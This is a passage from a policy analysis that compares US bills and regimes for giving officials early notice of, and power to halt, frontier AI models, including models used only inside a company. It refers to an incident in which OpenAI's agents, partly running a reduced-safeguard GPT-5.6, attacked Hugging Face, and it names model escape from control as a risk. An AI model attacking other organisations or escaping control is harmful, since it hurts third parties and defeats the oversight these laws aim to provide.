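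On 26 June, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although it had planned an open launch. It also told the government which partners were taking part. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Only 12 days passed between the preview and the approval, though officials had seen the models' capabilities beforehand. The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy group, concludes that a review backed by such a threat is voluntary "in name only".

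This shows that the federal government can act within days when it wants to. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they suit a model with foreign customers better than one used only inside the company. American rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export. That could restrict who works with an internal model, but it would not stop the company's American staff from using it. Officials would also have to know that the model existed before they could apply the controls.

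The administration has not clearly explained what would make a model fail. In August, five Democratic senators asked it about what they called unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). A developer that doesn't know the standard cannot test against it in advance, so more of the checking has to happen during the agency's six weeks.

### The bills in Congress

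By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several ways to give officials clearer powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

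#### SAFE AI Act

This bill is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment, so the bill clearly covers a model that a company never intends to release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

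CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in the work. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow more than twentyfold in that time. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). For more than a year, then, officials might have the power to stop a model without any new way of learning which one to stop. Congress could make developers' duty to give a brief notice of internal use start within weeks, because it doesn't depend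 on new standards or testing teams, which take time to build.

#### MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced this bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which private verification bodies assess models, and models need approval before release. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a formal version of what the administration already does. Because the approval requirement is tied to release, officials would have the most power over products and little over a model that stays in-house, unless other parts of the bill add duties for internal use.

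#### FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could therefore fall under the bill before it had a finished model or any customers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That wording covers work inside a company.

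Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Officials would learn about some of the most important internal uses. But the bill has no binding federal safety standards, and private bodies would do the assessments. According to the Washington Examiner piece, verifiers under the Obernolte–Trahan plan would report to CAISI at least twice a year. If the revised bill kept that schedule and officials relied on it alone, they could learn of a new internal model six months late.

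#### AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced this bill two days after OpenAI publicly linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems and report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

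Yet the bill would not have covered the attack that its sponsors were responding to. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains, it applies to systems offered to third parties, which the main model in the attack was not, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, that would exempt a new model until it had earned that much.

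#### Anthropic's draft

Under the draft that Anthropic privately gave to lawmakers, registered outside evaluators would regularly review each large developer. They would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control, according to Baker Botts. The department could seek a court order over a model's "release or use", and "use" could include a model that stays inside the company.

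Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's leaked draft bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The June export controls support his argument. The Commerce Department imposed them without asking a judge, while the draft would apparently have required the department to go to court and prove a much greater danger. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised changes after the criticism. Amodei's November outline goes further than the leaked draft. It calls for risk assessments before internal training and use, tests by government agencies or licensed bodies, and a power to block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass set limits without matching safeguards.

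Congress also has a narrower proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would direct CAISI to track how AI systems develop later models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This would help officials see a trend, though not necessarily a particular model.

#### Prospects

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. In early December, WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reported no clear consensus on which ideas might end up in final legislation. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats in January but usually need 60 votes to pass a bill. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, 80,000 Hours says mandatory incident reporting and kill switches might attract majorities that large, but is less hopeful about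 stronger rules. A modest notification duty may therefore become law well before any power to act on the notices.

### False reassurance

Three days after Axios reported the approval of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. A version of GPT-5.6 with reduced safeguards played a small part in the attack. The approval may have been sound, because customers got a version with stronger safeguards, but it did not mean that OpenAI had its models under control that week.

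A rushed test can mislead officials as well as the public. Suppose an agency tests 30 models a year, and three have a dangerous ability. If a four-week test detects the ability 80% of the time, the agency will miss an average of 0.6 dangerous models a year. If it shortens the test to two weeks and the detection rate falls to 40%, it will miss 1.8. Its annual report could look just as good, because it would still have tested 30 models.

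Companies may also use a notice as a defence. After an accident, a developer could point out that officials had known about the model for months and had not objected. Under the merger law, an agency that lets the waiting period expire can still sue over the deal later. An AI law should include a similar clause and state that receiving a notice does not imply approval. Amodei's outline would likewise leave companies liable for harm even if they had followed the new rules.

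A notice may be worse than no notice if it makes people less careful. This is most likely when the public knows that a regulator receives notices but not that it has one person to read them and nobody to test the models. A regulator could reduce the risk by publishing how many notices it received, how many models it tested and how long the tests took.

### Early knowledge in the wrong hands

The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples of how an administration could abuse secret control over releases. It could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other, or it could delay a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The group is a consistent critic of Trump, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic in June may have been legitimate. When the rules are secret,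 outsiders cannot tell a legitimate decision from a corrupt one.

Officials could also use notices to trade shares. An official who learns that a listed company has a much better model, or that its best model has attacked another firm, knows something that could move the company's share price. American law already forbids federal officials to trade on such information, but nobody could enforce the ban unless the agency recorded who had read each notice.

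These dangers grow with the agency's powers, so a rule that only requires notification carries less risk than one that requires approval. But officials with no power to act could do little with a true warning. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress.

Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. An order issued without hearing the other side generally lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it. Congress could let Commerce halt a model immediately but make the halt expire after 14 days unless a judge agreed to continue it. Officials could then act on preliminary evidence, and the company would soon get a hearing. The full tests take four weeks, so the judge would have to decide on partial results.

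### Two cases under each regime

The table applies each regime to the Hugging Face attack and to Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview, as if the rules had been fully in force at the time. It also includes the rule suggested earlier, which would require notice within five days of a model getting sensitive permissions or passing a compute threshold. The entries for the bills are based on the descriptions above and could change with the final texts.

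OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, so a duty to report the attack itself could not have made the company report it before then, however short the deadline.

| Regime | Hugging Face attack, 11–13 July | Mythos Preview, in use from 24 February | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Nobody, on the state's reading | Emergency office, in a quarterly summary, perhaps as late as 23 May | None to halt a model |
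| EU AI Act | AI Office, after 20 July, if the Act covers the internal model | AI Office, possibly during training, but perhaps only a compute figure | Demand access, require safeguards, restrict sale |
| Voluntary federal review | Nobody before the attack | Federal testers, up to 30 days before partners got the model | None in the order; export controls in practice |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators, before the attack if the test counted as deployment or they saw the message board | Government evaluators, before 24 February | Block release, emergency halt |
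| MONITOR Act | Nobody through licensing, for the unreleased model | Verifiers and the regulator, before release | Refuse approval |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Commerce, after 20 July, if the attack met the definition of an incident | Commerce, possibly months later through a verifier | Block dangerous models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody | Nobody during purely internal use | Shutdown orders, but not for these models |
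| Anthropic's draft | Commerce, after 20 July, if it counted as a major incident | Commerce, at release, or earlier if an evaluator saw an imminent risk | Ask a judge to halt the model |
| Five-day notice | The agency, by 12 July if the test passed the compute threshold on 7 July | The agency, by 1 March | None without another law |

The SAFE AI Act would work best in both cases, because evaluators inside the company would not have to wait for the company to recognise an incident. The five-day notice would have worked well for Mythos Preview, giving officials more than five weeks before the announcement. In the Hugging Face case, the notice might have arrived during the attack, when an official could have telephoned OpenAI's duty officer but could not have begun a useful test. An earlier notice, triggered when the research model first got broad permissions, would have helped only if OpenAI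 had known how much access its agents had.
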